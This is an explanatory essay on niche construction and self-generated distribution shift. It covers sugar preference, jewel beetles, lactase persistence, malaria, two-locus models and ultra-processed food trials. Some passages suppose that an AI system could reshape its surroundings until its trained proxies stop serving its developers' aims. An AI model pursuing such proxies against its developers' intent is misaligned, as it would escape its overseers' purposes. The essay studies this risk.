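# Niche construction and self-made distribution shift: how agents change the environment their drives were fitted to

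## What does it mean for an agent to change the environment its drives were fitted to?

Beavers dam streams and live in the ponds that form, and earthworms alter the soil they burrow through. Biologists use the term niche construction for the way organisms, through their activities and choices, change the environment that acts on them or on other organisms. Humans have done this more than any other species. According to ProSocial World's *Evolutionary Mismatch and How To Evaluate It* (2024), people lived as hunter-gatherers in small-scale societies only ten to fifteen thousand years ago. Some genetic evolution has occurred since then, but farms, cities and factories arrived much faster than natural selection could change human appetites.

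Hunger, a liking for sweet things and sexual desire once led people fairly reliably to survive and have children. People still have these drives but now live among doughnuts and contraceptives, which they invented partly to satisfy those drives. Several writers on artificial intelligence take this history as a warning. They suspect that a capable AI system could change its surroundings until the tendencies it got from training no longer led to what its developers intended. Others reply that these writers misread the history, or that it is a poor guide to AI.

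### How a proxy stands in for an objective

Natural selection favours traits that raise inclusive fitness, which is an organism's genetic contribution to later generations through its own offspring and its effect on relatives. A woman who saves her sister's child from starving raises her inclusive fitness about half as much as if she had saved her own child, because her sister's child shares on average half as many of her genes.

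No animal works out this sum before it eats. Animals respond to things they can detect on the spot, and selection favoured those whose responses happened to go along with fitness. A proxy, in this sense, is something an agent responds to or pursues that tracked the real objective under the conditions that shaped the agent. (With evolution, "objective" is a manner of speaking. Nobody set one; the word stands for whatever made some lineages outlast others.)

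The taste for sugar is the usual example. Reed and McDaniel (2006), in *The Human Sweet Tooth*, give two reasons why liking sweetness would have helped our ancestors. Sugar carries calories, and sweet things in nature are rarely poisonous. Babies like sweet food from birth. The adult brain makes up about 2% of body weight but uses about 20% of the body's energy at rest, and it runs mainly on glucose. Brand-Miller, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *A central role for dietary sugars in human evolution*, modelled four million years of diets and estimated that the earliest human ancestors probably got more than 65% of their energy from sugars in fruit and other sweet foods. They cite sweet taste receptors as one sign that dietary carbohydrates drove genetic selection. Without knowing anything about glucose, an ancestor who sought out ripe fruit got more fuel, raised more children on it, and passed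 the liking on.

Sweetness was never an exact proxy for energy. Ripe fruit is sweet but mostly water, while meat and nuts contain more energy per gram and hardly taste sweet. Sweetness only had to predict energy often enough to be useful among the foods then available.

Training can do the same to a machine. It adjusts a machine-learning system's many internal numbers step by step so that the system scores better on some measure. This gives the system trained dispositions, which are tendencies to act in certain ways, whether or not it has goals in a richer sense. A proxy can enter in two ways. The developers may choose a score that only approximates what they want, or the system may come to rely on a cue that merely accompanied good scores. For example, a program trained to predict car crashes using only data from summer driving might treat speed as almost the only danger, which could work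 well on dry roads.

In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes uses a fable to compare evolution with training. A designer called Ev builds humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to have high inclusive fitness. Ev fits a sweetness detector to the tongue, connects it to a reward in the brain, and successfully tries the design out in the Africa of the time. But Ev cannot tell from the trial whether these creatures seek nourishment or sweetness, because in that environment both drives would lead them to eat much the same things.

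### Meeting a new environment

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations that evolution or training fitted a system to and those it later encounters. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gives the example of a crash predictor that is trained on data from the summer and then encounters a snowy road. The program did not cause this shift, since the snow would have fallen whether or not it was running.

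The best-known animal case is the jewel beetle *Julodimorpha* in Western Australia. Males fly a metre or two above the ground looking for females, which are large and cannot fly. In September 1981 the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz were at Dongara when two males landed on a discarded beer bottle and tried to mate with it, according to Australian Geographic's *Australia’s beer-loving jewel beetle*. Gwynne and Rentz then set out four bottles. Within half an hour two of these had attracted beetles, and six males in all climbed on. WGBH's *The love that dared not speak its name* (2013) quotes their report that the males "did not leave unless displaced by us". One stayed while ants bit into his genitals. The bottles attracted males because the brown glass, with small bumps around its base, looked like a very big female. Beer was not the lure, since the bottles were long dry.

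For a male of this species, "large, brown and bumpy" had been a reliable proxy for "mate". Biologists would call the bottle a supernormal stimulus, an artificial stimulus that triggers an evolved response more strongly than the natural one did. But a count of males on four bottles shows only that glass attracts them, not that it attracts them more than a live female does. ProSocial World's tutorial describes a case with better evidence for such a preference. Many aquatic insects find water by the polarised light it reflects, and solar panels also reflect polarised light. Horváth and colleagues measured the reflections and gave insects a choice. The insects preferred the panels to water and laid their eggs on them. Adding white borders made the panels 10 to 26 times less attractive.

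ProSocial World calls such cases evolutionary mismatch. When the trait was once an adaptation, like the beetle's way of recognizing a mate, its mismatch with the selection pressures the organism now faces is often called adaptive lag.

The beetles did not produce the bottles and could not produce more, so the harm to them rose and fell with the habits of brewers and drinkers. Rentz told Live Science (*Why Beetles Have Sex with Beer Bottles*) that ants were dragging males off the glass and that pieces of many beetles lay around the more attractive bottles. Yet the species was never thought to be in danger, because most of the bush has no bottles. Science Network WA (2016) reports that males seem to have lost interest in newer bottles, which are mostly darker and lack the bumps, but that rangers in Kalbarri National Park had watched dozens of males trying to mate with fluorescent orange safety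 gear.

### Making one

Krueger and colleagues call distributional shift "auto-induced" when an algorithm's own behaviour causes it. A plainer name, which also fits animals, is self-generated distribution shift. In Byrnes's fable, Ev comes back after some thousands of generations and finds a species behaving oddly. The usual reason is an outside event, such as a colder climate or a new competitor. Less often, the species has caused the shift itself, perhaps by digging holes that slowly changed the soil. Byrnes judges that humans have caused a self-generated shift faster and wilder than any other.

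Confectionery is a small part of that. Reed and McDaniel write that, apart from honey, highly concentrated sweet foods and drinks were not part of the human diet until relatively recently. People learned to refine sugar from cane and later from beet, and used it first as a medicine and then as a food. In fruit, sugar usually comes with fibre and vitamins. The archaeologist Karen Hardy, a co-author of the study of dietary sugars, warns in the University of Glasgow's *How sugars influenced the evolution of our brains* (2026) that the refined sugars in sweets are very different. A boiled sweet has the sweet taste but lacks most of the nutrients that used to come with it.

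Whether a change is self-generated depends on who counts as the agent. Humans generated the change when they made beer bottles, which beetles then encountered. Similarly, a child in a sweet shop did not build the shop, so confectionery is self-generated only if the agent is a society or a line of generations rather than one person. The same choice comes up with AI, where the agent could be a single running system or a population of them.

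A self-generated shift can also be good. Krueger and colleagues describe a second program for cars, which warns drivers of imminent collisions. If it works, drivers brake and the predicted collisions do not happen, so the program has changed its own data in the way its makers hoped.

### The loop

Self-generated shift has a structure that snow and beer bottles lack. It goes in four steps:

1. An agent's drives guide its actions. People who like sweetness look for ways to get more of it.
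2. Those actions change the environment. People plant cane, build refineries and work out recipes.
3. The changed environment offers new options, such as toffee, ice cream and cola.
4. The agent chooses among the new options with its old drives.

The fourth step leads back to the first. The money people spend on toffee pays for making more, and a confectioner who finds a recipe people like better will sell more toffee.

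When an agent causes the shift itself, the change tends to favour whatever satisfies the drive, because the drive guided the agent's search. A shift from outside can go in any direction. A new plant that spreads into a valley, for example, may be sweet, bitter or tasteless. If the agent can reach any situation where the proxy and the objective diverge, its search for more of the proxy is fairly likely to lead it there.

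Harm follows only if two further conditions hold. The drives must stay the same while the options change, and the new options must deliver the proxy without the objective. The first condition may fail because selection or retraining adapts the drives to the new options. People also change the drives themselves, and Byrnes gives the example of those who dislike their hunger and take Ozempic, a drug that curbs appetite. The second condition fails for many things that people make to satisfy a drive, such as cooked roots, because they also serve the old objective well.

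### A forager with invented numbers

Suppose a forager knows three wild foods and always eats the sweetest one available. One day the forager makes a fourth food by boiling down some fig juice and throwing away the pulp. Every number in this example is invented, and "nutritional value" means all the good a food does the forager, minus the harm.

| Food | Sweetness | Nutritional value |
|---|---|---|
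| Figs | 6 | 8 |
| Berries | 4 | 6 |
| Roots | 2 | 4 |
| Boiled-down syrup (new) | 10 | 1 |

The two rankings put the wild foods in the same order, so a forager who chooses the sweetest food eats figs and gets 8, the best result available. Once there is syrup, the forager chooses that instead and gets 1, the worst result. Choosing at random among the four foods would yield 4.75 on average, so choosing by sweetness now does much worse than chance.

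The forager hasn't changed, and the figs are still there. It still ranks figs, berries and roots in the right order by sweetness. But that no longer helps, because the forager eats only what it ranks highest, which is now the new food.

If the fourth food is instead a strange plant from outside with a sweetness of 3, the forager keeps eating figs and comes to no harm, however bad the plant is. A new food can do harm only if its sweetness is above 6, and a random plant may well fall short. The syrup's sweetness was not random, because the forager kept tasting it and stopped when it was sweeter than anything else.

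The wild half of the example has a real counterpart among the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania. For *Tubers as fallback foods and their impact on Hadza hunter-gatherers*, researchers asked them to rank tubers, berries, meat, baobab and honey from photographs. Honey came first. Tubers came last, which the researchers had expected because tubers are low in calories. *Honey, Hadza, hunter-gatherers, and human evolution* (Marlowe, Berbesque and colleagues, 2014) describes honey as the most energy-dense food in nature, so preference matches energy content at the two ends of the ranking.

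The syrup half of the example assumes for simplicity that sweeter is always better, which isn't true for everyone. Reed and McDaniel describe some tasters whose liking rises with sugar concentration up to a middle range and then falls, and others whose liking levels off but never drops. If the forager's liking peaked at 6, the syrup would be too sweet and the forager would choose the figs. So the damage depends on the shape of the drive as well as on the new food, and a drive with a ceiling is safer than one without.

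### Two questions

The example shows that the loop can do harm, but not whether human history follows this pattern, which Byrnes describes as a matter of dispute. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who write about the dangers of advanced AI, think it does, because humans grew clever enough to reason about inclusive fitness but invented condoms instead of pursuing it. Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace disagree because humans have not gone extinct and most of them still want children. Part of the dispute is about how to measure harm. ProSocial World's tutorial counts harm to either fitness or welfare as a mismatch, and the two can differ widely. For example, a disease that strikes late in life may cause great suffering but hardly change how many descendants a person leaves. Sugar could likewise be harmful by one measure and not the other.

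The other question is whether AI systems would repeat the pattern. They would need enough freedom to alter their surroundings, and their dispositions would have to stay fixed while they did so. The human case may make this seem more or less likely than it is. Ev left humanity alone for 100,000 years, whereas developers can test a system before release, monitor it in use and retrain it. But humans needed thousands of years to get from honey to cola, and an AI system might need much less time.

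## How does niche construction work, and does it count as a separate cause of evolution?

In Byrnes's fable, a species may dig holes that slowly change the soil it lives in. Earthworms do this, and Charles Darwin published a book about them in 1881. For most of the following century, though, evolutionary biologists wrote far more about how environments affect organisms than about the reverse. Niche construction theory began as a complaint about this imbalance. Its supporters then claimed that niche construction is itself an evolutionary process, comparable to natural selection, which many of their colleagues think is mistaken.

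### From Waddington to a named theory

The British biologist Conrad Waddington argued in 1959 that animals choose and change their surroundings throughout their lives, and so partly determine what selection favours in them. He called this the "exploitive system" and complained that the modern synthesis, the mid-century union of Darwin's theory with genetics, had left it out. Nobody took up the idea, which Odling-Smee, Laland and Feldman (2003) suggest in *Niche Construction* may have been because Waddington studied how organisms develop rather than how populations evolve.

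Nest building makes it hard to maintain the view, held by his contemporaries the palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson and the geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky, that humans are almost alone in changing their environment to any important degree. Laland and Sterelny (2006), in *Seven Reasons (Not) to Neglect Niche Construction*, count about 9,500 known species of ants and 2,000 of termites, almost all of which build nests, as do most of the 9,000 or more species of birds.

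In essays from 1982 and 1983, the Harvard geneticist Richard Lewontin attacked the usual picture of adaptation, in which the environment poses a problem, organisms offer solutions, and selection picks the best one. "Organisms do not adapt to their environments," he wrote; "they construct them". Most readers took this as one more part of his campaign against explaining every trait as an adaptation, according to *An introduction to niche construction theory* (Laland, Matthews and Feldman, 2016).

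The Oxford biologist John Odling-Smee coined the term "niche construction" in 1988 and was the first to argue that it should count as an evolutionary process. He, Kevin Laland and the Stanford geneticist Marcus Feldman published mathematical models in the 1990s and the book in 2003. In their review, *Niche Markets*, Manning and Godfray (2004) called the book "a work of advocacy", which seems fair because the book calls for a reformulation of evolutionary theory.

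### Lewontin's two pairs of equations

Lewontin expressed his objection in mathematical form. Let *O* stand for the state of the organisms and *E* for the state of their environment. Then dO/dt and dE/dt are the rates at which each of them changes over time. The usual picture of evolution amounts to this pair of equations:

dO/dt = f(O, E)

dE/dt = g(E)

How the organisms evolve depends on what they are like already and on their environment, but the environment changes only through causes of its own. Anyone who knew the function g could work out the whole future of the environment without knowing whether anything lived in it. The snow that surprised the crash predictor in the earlier example was a change of this kind. Lewontin thought that a different pair described nature better:

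dO/dt = f(O, E)

dE/dt = g(O, E)

The only difference is the extra *O* in the second line, but it means the two equations now have to be solved together. To predict how beavers will evolve, you have to know what they have done to their stream, which depends on how many beavers live there.

These equations are only a sketch, since Lewontin left f and g unspecified. The second pair holds even if organisms have a tiny effect on their environment, in which case the first pair is a good enough approximation. Biologists have to find out how much the extra *O* matters for each species.

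### Starting a change or cancelling one

Odling-Smee and his co-authors classify niche construction in two ways. Inceptive construction starts a change in the environment, while counteractive construction cancels one. An organism can do either by altering the place where it lives (perturbation) or by moving somewhere else (relocation). Relocation counts as niche construction because it changes the selection pressures the organism faces. O'Brien and Laland (2012) give human examples of all four combinations in *Genes, Culture, and Agriculture*.

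| | Perturbation | Relocation |
|---|---|---|
| Inceptive | Clearing forest for fields | Spreading out of Africa into new climates |
| Counteractive | Building shelters for livestock as temperatures fall | Herders leaving an area because its climate is getting worse |

Earthworms are an example of counteractive construction. Their ancestors lived in water, and they still have the kidneys of a freshwater animal, which produce large amounts of urine. An animal with such kidneys ought to dry out on land, but worms solve most of their problems with water and salt by tunnelling, secreting mucus and dragging leaves underground. In temperate grassland they can swallow up to 90 tons of soil per hectare in a year. Odling-Smee and colleagues point out that worms have evolved few of the bodily features expected in a land animal, because they have changed the soil to suit the bodies they already had.

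O'Brien and Laland list earthworms as a classic *inceptive* case because burrowing gives soil a new structure and chemistry, and they call only some of its effects counteractive. Worms cancel the effects that moving from water to land would have on their kidneys, but their skin and mucus have probably evolved in response to soil changes that worms started.

A worm hatches into soil that many generations of worms have already altered. Odling-Smee calls this ecological inheritance, meaning that one generation leaves the next a changed environment with changed selection pressures. Weather and other animals soon destroy spiders' webs, so each spider inherits the genes for web-building and has to build its own. Webs have still affected how spiders evolve. Some African spiders, for example, put dummy spiders in their webs, probably to distract birds. An ecological inheritance can last for one generation,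 like the foreign nest a cuckoo chick inherits from its mother, or build up over billions of years, like the 21% oxygen atmosphere produced by photosynthesising organisms.

Inheriting an environment is more like inheriting a house than inheriting genes, because nothing has to copy itself. Organisms can inherit an environment at any age, from unrelated organisms or from other species. But a change to the environment affects evolution only if it lasts, or each generation repeats it, for long enough to alter which genes selection favors. Often something else erases the change first.

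### Milk

The best-studied inceptive case in humans is dairy farming. Babies produce lactase, an enzyme that splits the milk sugar lactose into two simpler sugars the gut can absorb. Most people largely stop producing it after weaning. Those who continue, a trait called lactase persistence, make up nearly 35% of the world's population, according to *Unlocking Ethiopia’s genomic landscape and its global significance* (2026), but more than 95% of some northern European groups. *Why and when was lactase persistence selected for?* (2020) reports that the trait is almost absent where people kept no animals they could milk.

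The usual explanation for why many adults can digest lactose is that dairying added it to the adult diet, and adults who could digest it had more surviving children. In 1989, Feldman and Luca Cavalli-Sforza checked whether this could have happened in the time available, which they took to be about 6,000 years, or 300 generations. In their model, it could if the children of milk drinkers nearly always drank milk too, but if many of them did not, the gene spread only under unrealistically strong selection.

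Early ancient-DNA work supported this order of events. O'Brien and Laland cite a 2007 study that did not find the European persistence allele (a version of a gene) in farmers who lived 7,000 to 8,000 years ago. *The selection landscape and genetic legacy of ancient Eurasians* (2024) draws on many more ancient genomes and dates the start of the allele's rise to about 6,000 years ago, after farming had reached Europe.

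But newer work has changed two parts of the story, the first being the strength of selection. O'Brien and Laland quote an estimate from modern Scandinavians that the allele gave its carriers an advantage of 9% to 19% per generation. The estimate from the ancient genomes is about 1.9%, which is still the strongest signal of selection in that study. An allele whose odds grow by 1.9% each generation takes roughly 240 generations, or about 6,000 years, to go from 1% of a population to half of it, compared with a little over 50 generations at 9%.

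The other is the link between milk and the allele. *1,000 ancient genomes uncover 10,000 years of natural selection in Europe* (2022) cites evidence that people used milk well before selection began to favour the allele. Processing the milk may have helped them digest it. *Dairying and the evolution and consequences of lactase persistence in humans* (2023) notes that fermenting milk into yogurt lowers its lactose and that in cheese-making much of the lactose drains off with the whey. Curtis (2023), in *Increased calorie gain from lactose digestion could contribute to selection*, points out that most adults without lactase persistence can drink milk freely.

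This leaves it unclear what advantage the allele gave. Curtis proposes that it let people get more calories out of the same milk. Others think it mattered mainly when food was scarce, or that it helped people absorb calcium where they were short of vitamin D. The 2024 study also found that other variants in the same stretch of DNA started to spread before the persistence allele did, so selection may have been acting there for another reason too.

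The main claim still holds, because dairying came before the allele spread. But it looks doubtful that the new food promptly created strong selection for people who could digest it. Yogurt and cheese may explain part of the delay. Making them removes lactose before anyone eats it, so early dairy farmers probably weakened the selection pressure they had created, much as earthworms weaken the pressure for a better kidney.

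### Yams and malaria

Kwa-speaking farmers in West Africa have cleared forest to grow yams and other crops for at least several thousand years. With fewer trees, more water stood on the ground after heavy rain. The mosquito *Anopheles gambiae* breeds best in sunlit pools, so it multiplied, and so did the malaria parasite it carries.

Malaria in turn changed which human genes helped people survive. The sickle-cell allele alters haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. In people with one copy, some infected red cells take on a sickle shape, and the spleen removes them along with the parasites inside. People with two copies have sickle-cell disease, which is often fatal without treatment. O'Brien and Laland report that the allele became more common among the yam growers, but not among neighbouring Kwa speakers who farmed differently. This difference is the main reason to attribute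 the increase to the clearings rather than the region's climate. However, the comparison is not an experiment, and the groups may differ in other ways.

Hunger led the yam farmers to clear the forest, and the yams fed them, but the clearing also brought mosquitoes. Unlike the milk that dairy farmers wanted and got, the mosquitoes were a harmful side effect. So people can change their environment to satisfy a drive, get the benefit that the drive served, and still end up in conditions that their bodies are badly suited to.

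### Two genes and a resource

In *The evolutionary consequences of niche construction* (1996), Laland, Odling-Smee and Feldman modelled a population with two loci (positions of genes on a chromosome). Alleles at the first locus affect how much an organism adds to some resource in the environment, and the amount of that resource determines which allele does better at the second. Their short article *Niche Construction*, from the same year, uses earthworms as an example. The first locus might influence how much soil a worm processes, and the second how much mucus it secretes.

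In the 1996 model the resource depended only on what the population did, as *Cultural Niche construction and human evolution* explains. Three years later Laland, Odling-Smee and Feldman, in *Evolutionary consequences of niche construction and their implications for ecology*, let the resource also renew itself or run down independently. If we leave out organisms that use the resource up, the rule has this form:

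R(now) = a × R(one generation ago) + b × p + c

R is the amount of the resource on a scale from 0 to 1, and p is the frequency of the constructing allele at the first locus. The number a is the fraction of the old resource that remains, b is how much construction adds, and c is what arrives from elsewhere. Without construction, R settles at c/(1 − a).

In a small example with invented numbers, 80% of soil quality lasts from one generation to the next (a = 0.8), worms supply the rest (b = 0.2), and nothing arrives from elsewhere (c = 0). At the second locus, allele A does better than its rival when soil quality is above 0.5 and worse when it is below. The burrowing allele starts from zero and gains 10 percentage points a generation until every worm has it in generation 10. Then a new predator that hunts burrowing worms makes the allele decline at the same pace.

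| Generation | Frequency of burrowing allele | Soil quality | Allele A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.23 | Losing |
| 8 | 0.8 | 0.47 | Losing |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.55 | Gaining |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.64 | Gaining |
| 12 | 0.8 | 0.72 | Gaining |
| 17 | 0.3 | 0.54 | Gaining |
| 18 | 0.2 | 0.47 | Losing |

If soil quality depended only on living worms, A would start to gain in generation 6. It starts in generation 9 instead because the soil still reflects earlier generations that burrowed less. The burrowing allele starts to decline after generation 10, but the soil keeps improving until generation 12, and A keeps spreading through generation 17. By then the burrowing allele is down to 30%. Niche construction theorists call this evolutionary momentum: a population keeps evolving in one direction after the original selection has stopped or reversed.

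The same delay can cause inertia, in which a population hardly responds to selection for many generations or needs unusually strong selection to move it from a stable state. In the example, A becomes rarer for eight generations before conditions favour it. If it was rare at the start, it might have died out by then, and the improved soil can't bring it back. Even if a few copies survive, they need many generations to become common. Until then, most worms have the wrong allele for the soil that worms have made, a case of adaptive lag that the population caused itself.

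Niche construction can also change where a population ends up. Suppose allele A reduces its carriers' number of offspring by 2% in any soil but also raises it by 5% in good soil. A takes over if burrowing worms improve the soil and disappears if they don't, even though the outside environment is the same. The sickle-cell allele is a real example with a different outcome. Without malaria, selection would steadily remove the allele because two copies are so harmful. Where malaria is common, people with one copy do better than people with none or two, so both versions of the gene persist. A population whose own land clearing causes its malaria has in effect created this balance itself.

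Silver and Di Paolo (2006), in *Spatial effects favour the evolution of niche construction*, added space to a two-locus model, so that individuals mainly affected the resources near them. Under a wide range of conditions, the constructing allele spread to the whole population through its own effects. Constructors improve the resource nearby, which makes allele A spread there. Since the individuals with A are mostly the constructors' neighbours and relatives, they tend to carry the constructing allele too, and it spreads along with A. O'Brien and Laland report that the same can happen with a costly cultural practice such as planting a crop. A habit of changing the environment can therefore become universal even if it doesn't directly benefit those who have it.

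These models show what could happen, but real organisms have far more than two relevant genes. Laland and Sterelny reply that other mathematical methods give similar results. The field evidence is more limited. Laland and colleagues admit that for many nests and burrows, nobody has yet shown that building them affected the later evolution of the builder or any other species. They repeat a proposed test for such claims, which requires showing that an organism significantly changes its environment, that the change alters selection on some population, and that this population then evolves because of it. Experiments with microbes have met this standard.

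### Is it a separate process?

Before the term "niche construction" existed, Richard Dawkins explained beaver dams by arguing in *The Extended Phenotype* (1982) that genes can have effects outside the body. Beavers with genes for better dams leave more young, so those genes spread, just as genes for better teeth do. On this view the dam is a product of natural selection, and biologists need no second process to explain it. Dawkins later wrote that they should abandon the phrase "niche construction" "forthwith".

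His theory leaves some things out. A dam affects selection on much else in a beaver, from its social behaviour to the diseases it catches, and the dam may outlast the beavers that built it. Organisms also change their environments in ways that no gene was selected to produce. There is no gene for dairy farming, for example, and snails in the Negev desert make soil without being adapted for it. They swallow limestone to eat the lichens that grow inside it, then excrete the rock as soil, about a ton per hectare each year.

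Dawkins also argues that causation runs only from genes to bodies, because mutations sometimes change bodies but altering a body does not alter its genes. Laland and Sterelny accept this for bodies but argue that causation runs both ways between genes and environments. If organisms keep changing their environment in the same way for many generations, different genes become common, as happened when dairy farming spread genes for digesting milk in adulthood.

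The most useful account of the disagreement is *The Niche Construction Perspective* (Scott-Phillips, Laland and colleagues, 2014), which both sides wrote together. Four sceptics drafted it, sent it to Laland for comments, and then made him a co-author. The five agree about nearly all the facts. They agree that organisms change their environments, that biologists have studied this since Darwin, and that standard theory can explain lactase persistence. They even agree that niche construction theory makes no prediction that standard theory could not in principle have made.

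Supporters and sceptics disagree about what counts as an evolutionary process. Sceptics define it as something that changes how common genes are, and they count four: natural selection, mutation, migration and genetic drift, which is random change in gene frequencies. Dairying changed the human diet, and natural selection then changed human genes. A shift in climate could also have changed the diet, and no one calls climate an evolutionary process. The sceptics argue that adding niche construction to the list confuses a process with something that can trigger it.

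Laland answers that dairying differs from a change in the weather because people's knowledge guided it, so it was not random, and because it grew or shrank with the number of people who farmed. He would count anything that regularly biases the direction or speed of evolution as an evolutionary process. The biologist John Endler's 1986 list of 21 evolutionary processes, which Laland and Sterelny cite, offers some precedent because it includes several that only affect evolution's rate or direction. Scott-Phillips and colleagues say the narrower definition is probably the majority view.

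Supporters and sceptics also disagree about whether biologists have neglected niche construction. Supporters define it to include everything an organism does to the world, even the layer of warm, moist air around a mammal. Sceptics argue that biologists can't have neglected something so broad, because research on mate choice, cooperation and coevolution is all about organisms that change each other's selection pressures. Laland replies that this research was piecemeal and mostly concerned direct interactions between organisms, and that it paid less attention to cases where one generation alters the soil or water and a much later one has to live with the change.

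The sceptics seem to have the stronger case that biology doesn't need a new theory. Laland, Odling-Smee and Feldman found momentum and inertia by adding one equation for the environment to ordinary population genetics, and a sceptic would accept every part of that method. But Laland has a point that it matters whether people would actually have studied these effects, not only whether they could have. Researchers who treat the environment as a given have little reason to add that equation. Beyond that, whether to call niche construction a "process" seems largely a matter of definition.

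The argument has continued without settling much. *Niche construction in evolutionary theory*, a 2017 critique in the *Journal of Genetics*, has a subtitle asking whether the field is "the construction of an academic niche", and the journal published a comment on it that July. In 2006, Laland and Gillian Brown made a separate and bolder claim that human niche construction usually improves people's fit to their environment. A biologist could accept or reject that claim under any definition of an evolutionary process.

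Self-made mismatch does not depend on that definition either. It requires only that organisms change their environment and that their traits take time to catch up, and both sides accept this. The more relevant disagreement is over whether change made by organisms differs from change in the weather. Laland is right that knowledge and drives guide it, which is why people who like sweetness end up with more sweet food. But the same sort of guided activity also produced the mosquitoes in the yam fields, an effect nobody sought. A species can therefore become mismatched to its environment by getting what it seeks or through a side effect it never noticed. In either case, its traits may take a long time to catch up. Adapting to milk required a change in the production of only one enzyme, yet about 6,000 years later most adults in the world still do not produce it.

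## Why do human drives misfire in the food supply and cities that humans built?

Shops stock sweet and fatty foods because people buy them, so the modern food supply gives people what they seek. Cities did harm mostly through side effects that people did not seek, such as measles in London. A drive misfires only if it leads people to something that no longer serves them as it once did. Some of the harms of food and cities fit that description, while others occur because the body has met something new.

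### How sellers find a supernormal stimulus

Newly hatched herring gulls beg for food by pecking at the parent's bill, which is yellow with a red spot near the tip. In the 1940s the Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen, working with Albert Perdeck, held models in front of chicks and counted the pecks. A thin red rod with three white bands got more pecks than a lifelike model of a gull's head. Tinbergen also reported that an oystercatcher, a wading bird, would try to sit on a giant artificial egg rather than its own. These tests compared the exaggerated object with the ordinary one, which the counts of jewel beetles on bottles did not do.

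Preferring bigger eggs did oystercatchers no harm as long as none of them laid a giant one. Selection can correct a preference only over the range of things that animals encounter, so the preference may keep getting stronger beyond that range.

Tinbergen found the red rod by trying many models and counting the responses to each. Food companies do much the same when they test recipes on tasters, sell the ones people like best and drop products that sell badly. Competitors copy whatever succeeds. None of these companies needs to know why customers prefer one biscuit to another, or to want anyone to overeat.

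This search can go further than an accidental change of environment. Suppose the appeal of all possible recipes follows a bell curve. A new food found by accident is a single draw from the curve, as likely to fall below the average as above it. The best of 10 recipes will on average lie about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. A company can then start the next round from the winner. Brewers, by contrast, were not trying to attract beetles, and would probably not have removed the bumps from their bottles if every beetle had earned them money.

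But sellers look for foods that people will buy, and that depends on more than taste. *Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain* (Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues, 2019) estimated that the ingredients for a week of meals at 2,000 kilocalories a day cost $106 when the meals were made mostly of industrial products and $151 when they were cooked from whole foods. Kevin Hall told Liebman of *Nutrition Action* magazine that the United States produces 15,000 kilocalories of corn, soy, wheat and rice per person per day, a glut that grew out of efforts to prevent famine. Much of it becomes cheap ingredients. So sellers may settle on a food that is only moderately delicious but costs little, keeps for months and needs no cooking.

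### Feeding trials

Nutrition researchers call many of these products ultra-processed. The term comes from Nova, which sorts foods into four groups by how they are processed. Foods in the most processed group, such as sweets, breakfast cereals and mass-produced bread, are industrial formulations of extracted ingredients and additives.

Hall and colleagues ran the first randomised trial of an ultra-processed diet. They kept 20 adults in a ward at the US National Institutes of Health for four weeks. Each person spent two weeks on that diet and two on an unprocessed one, in random order. The researchers served about twice as much food as people needed and told them to eat as much or as little as they liked. The two sets of meals offered similar amounts of calories, sugar, fat, fibre and salt. On the ultra-processed diet, people ate 508 more kilocalories a day and gained 0.9 kg, while on the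 unprocessed diet they lost 0.9 kg. Some of the weight change was probably water, because they also ate more salt on the ultra-processed diet.

People rated the ultra-processed diet about as pleasant as the other one. *Ultra-Processing or Oral Processing*, a 2020 paper, points out that this does not confirm the popular idea that such foods are unnaturally appealing. The ratings don't refute the idea either, because people gave them after one bite of a free meal they had not chosen, which reveals little about what they would buy in a supermarket.

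The diets differed in two other ways that could explain the result. Solid food in the ultra-processed meals had about 85% more calories per gram. The researchers had evened out the overall figure by dissolving fibre in the drinks, but drinks do little to fill people up. People also ate the ultra-processed meals faster, by about 7 grams a minute, perhaps because soft food needs less chewing. Another possibility is that people keep eating until they have had enough protein, and the ultra-processed diet contained slightly less of it. Hall and colleagues calculated that this could account for at most about half of the extra calories.

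It is also unclear which diet was the unusual one. After two weeks of ultra-processed food, most of the participants' blood measurements were similar to those taken on arrival, so they had probably been eating that way at home. A reanalysis of the same data, *Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake*, describes the result as a decrease in intake on the unprocessed diet and attributes it to "human nutritional intelligence."

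Hall then designed a second trial to separate the effects of energy density from those of what he calls hyperpalatable foods, which are high in fat and sugar, fat and salt, or carbohydrate and salt. The registry entry, NIDDK's *Effect of Ultra-processed Versus Unprocessed Diets on Energy Metabolism*, lists four diets. Hall told Liebman the results for the first half of the participants.

| Diet | Calories per gram | Hyperpalatable foods | Intake |
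|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally processed | Low | Few | (Baseline) |
| Ultra-processed | High | Many | About 1,000 kcal a day more |
| Ultra-processed | High | Few | More, but perhaps by less |
| Ultra-processed | Low | Few | No overeating |

The diet in the last row still contained dyes, preservatives and emulsifiers. If the second half of the participants behaved like the first, additives are probably not a major reason people overeat, though the trial did not test them directly.

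Forde, Heuven and colleagues (2025), in *Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets*, tested the other possible cause, eating speed. Their 41 participants in the Netherlands spent two weeks on foods whose texture makes people eat slowly and two weeks on foods whose texture lets them eat fast. Both diets were about 95% ultra-processed, with the same calories per gram, and people liked them equally. The researchers filmed weekday meals to check eating speed. People ate 369 kilocalories a day less on the slow diet, and the difference did not fade over the two weeks. Their weight did not differ between the diets, although they lost 0.43 kg of fat on the slow one. Fat supplied 33% of the calories on the fast diet and 22% on the slow one, but Forde and colleagues found that this did not explain the difference in calorie intake.

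Density and softness, which industrial food often has, can each raise intake. *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines on weight* (Dicken, Jassil and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial closest to ordinary life, UPDATE, which ran in England. Researchers delivered a minimally processed diet and an ultra-processed diet, for eight weeks each, to the homes of 55 overweight or obese adults. Both diets followed the government's advice on healthy eating. People lost 2.06% of their weight on the minimally processed diet and 1.05% on the ultra-processed one.

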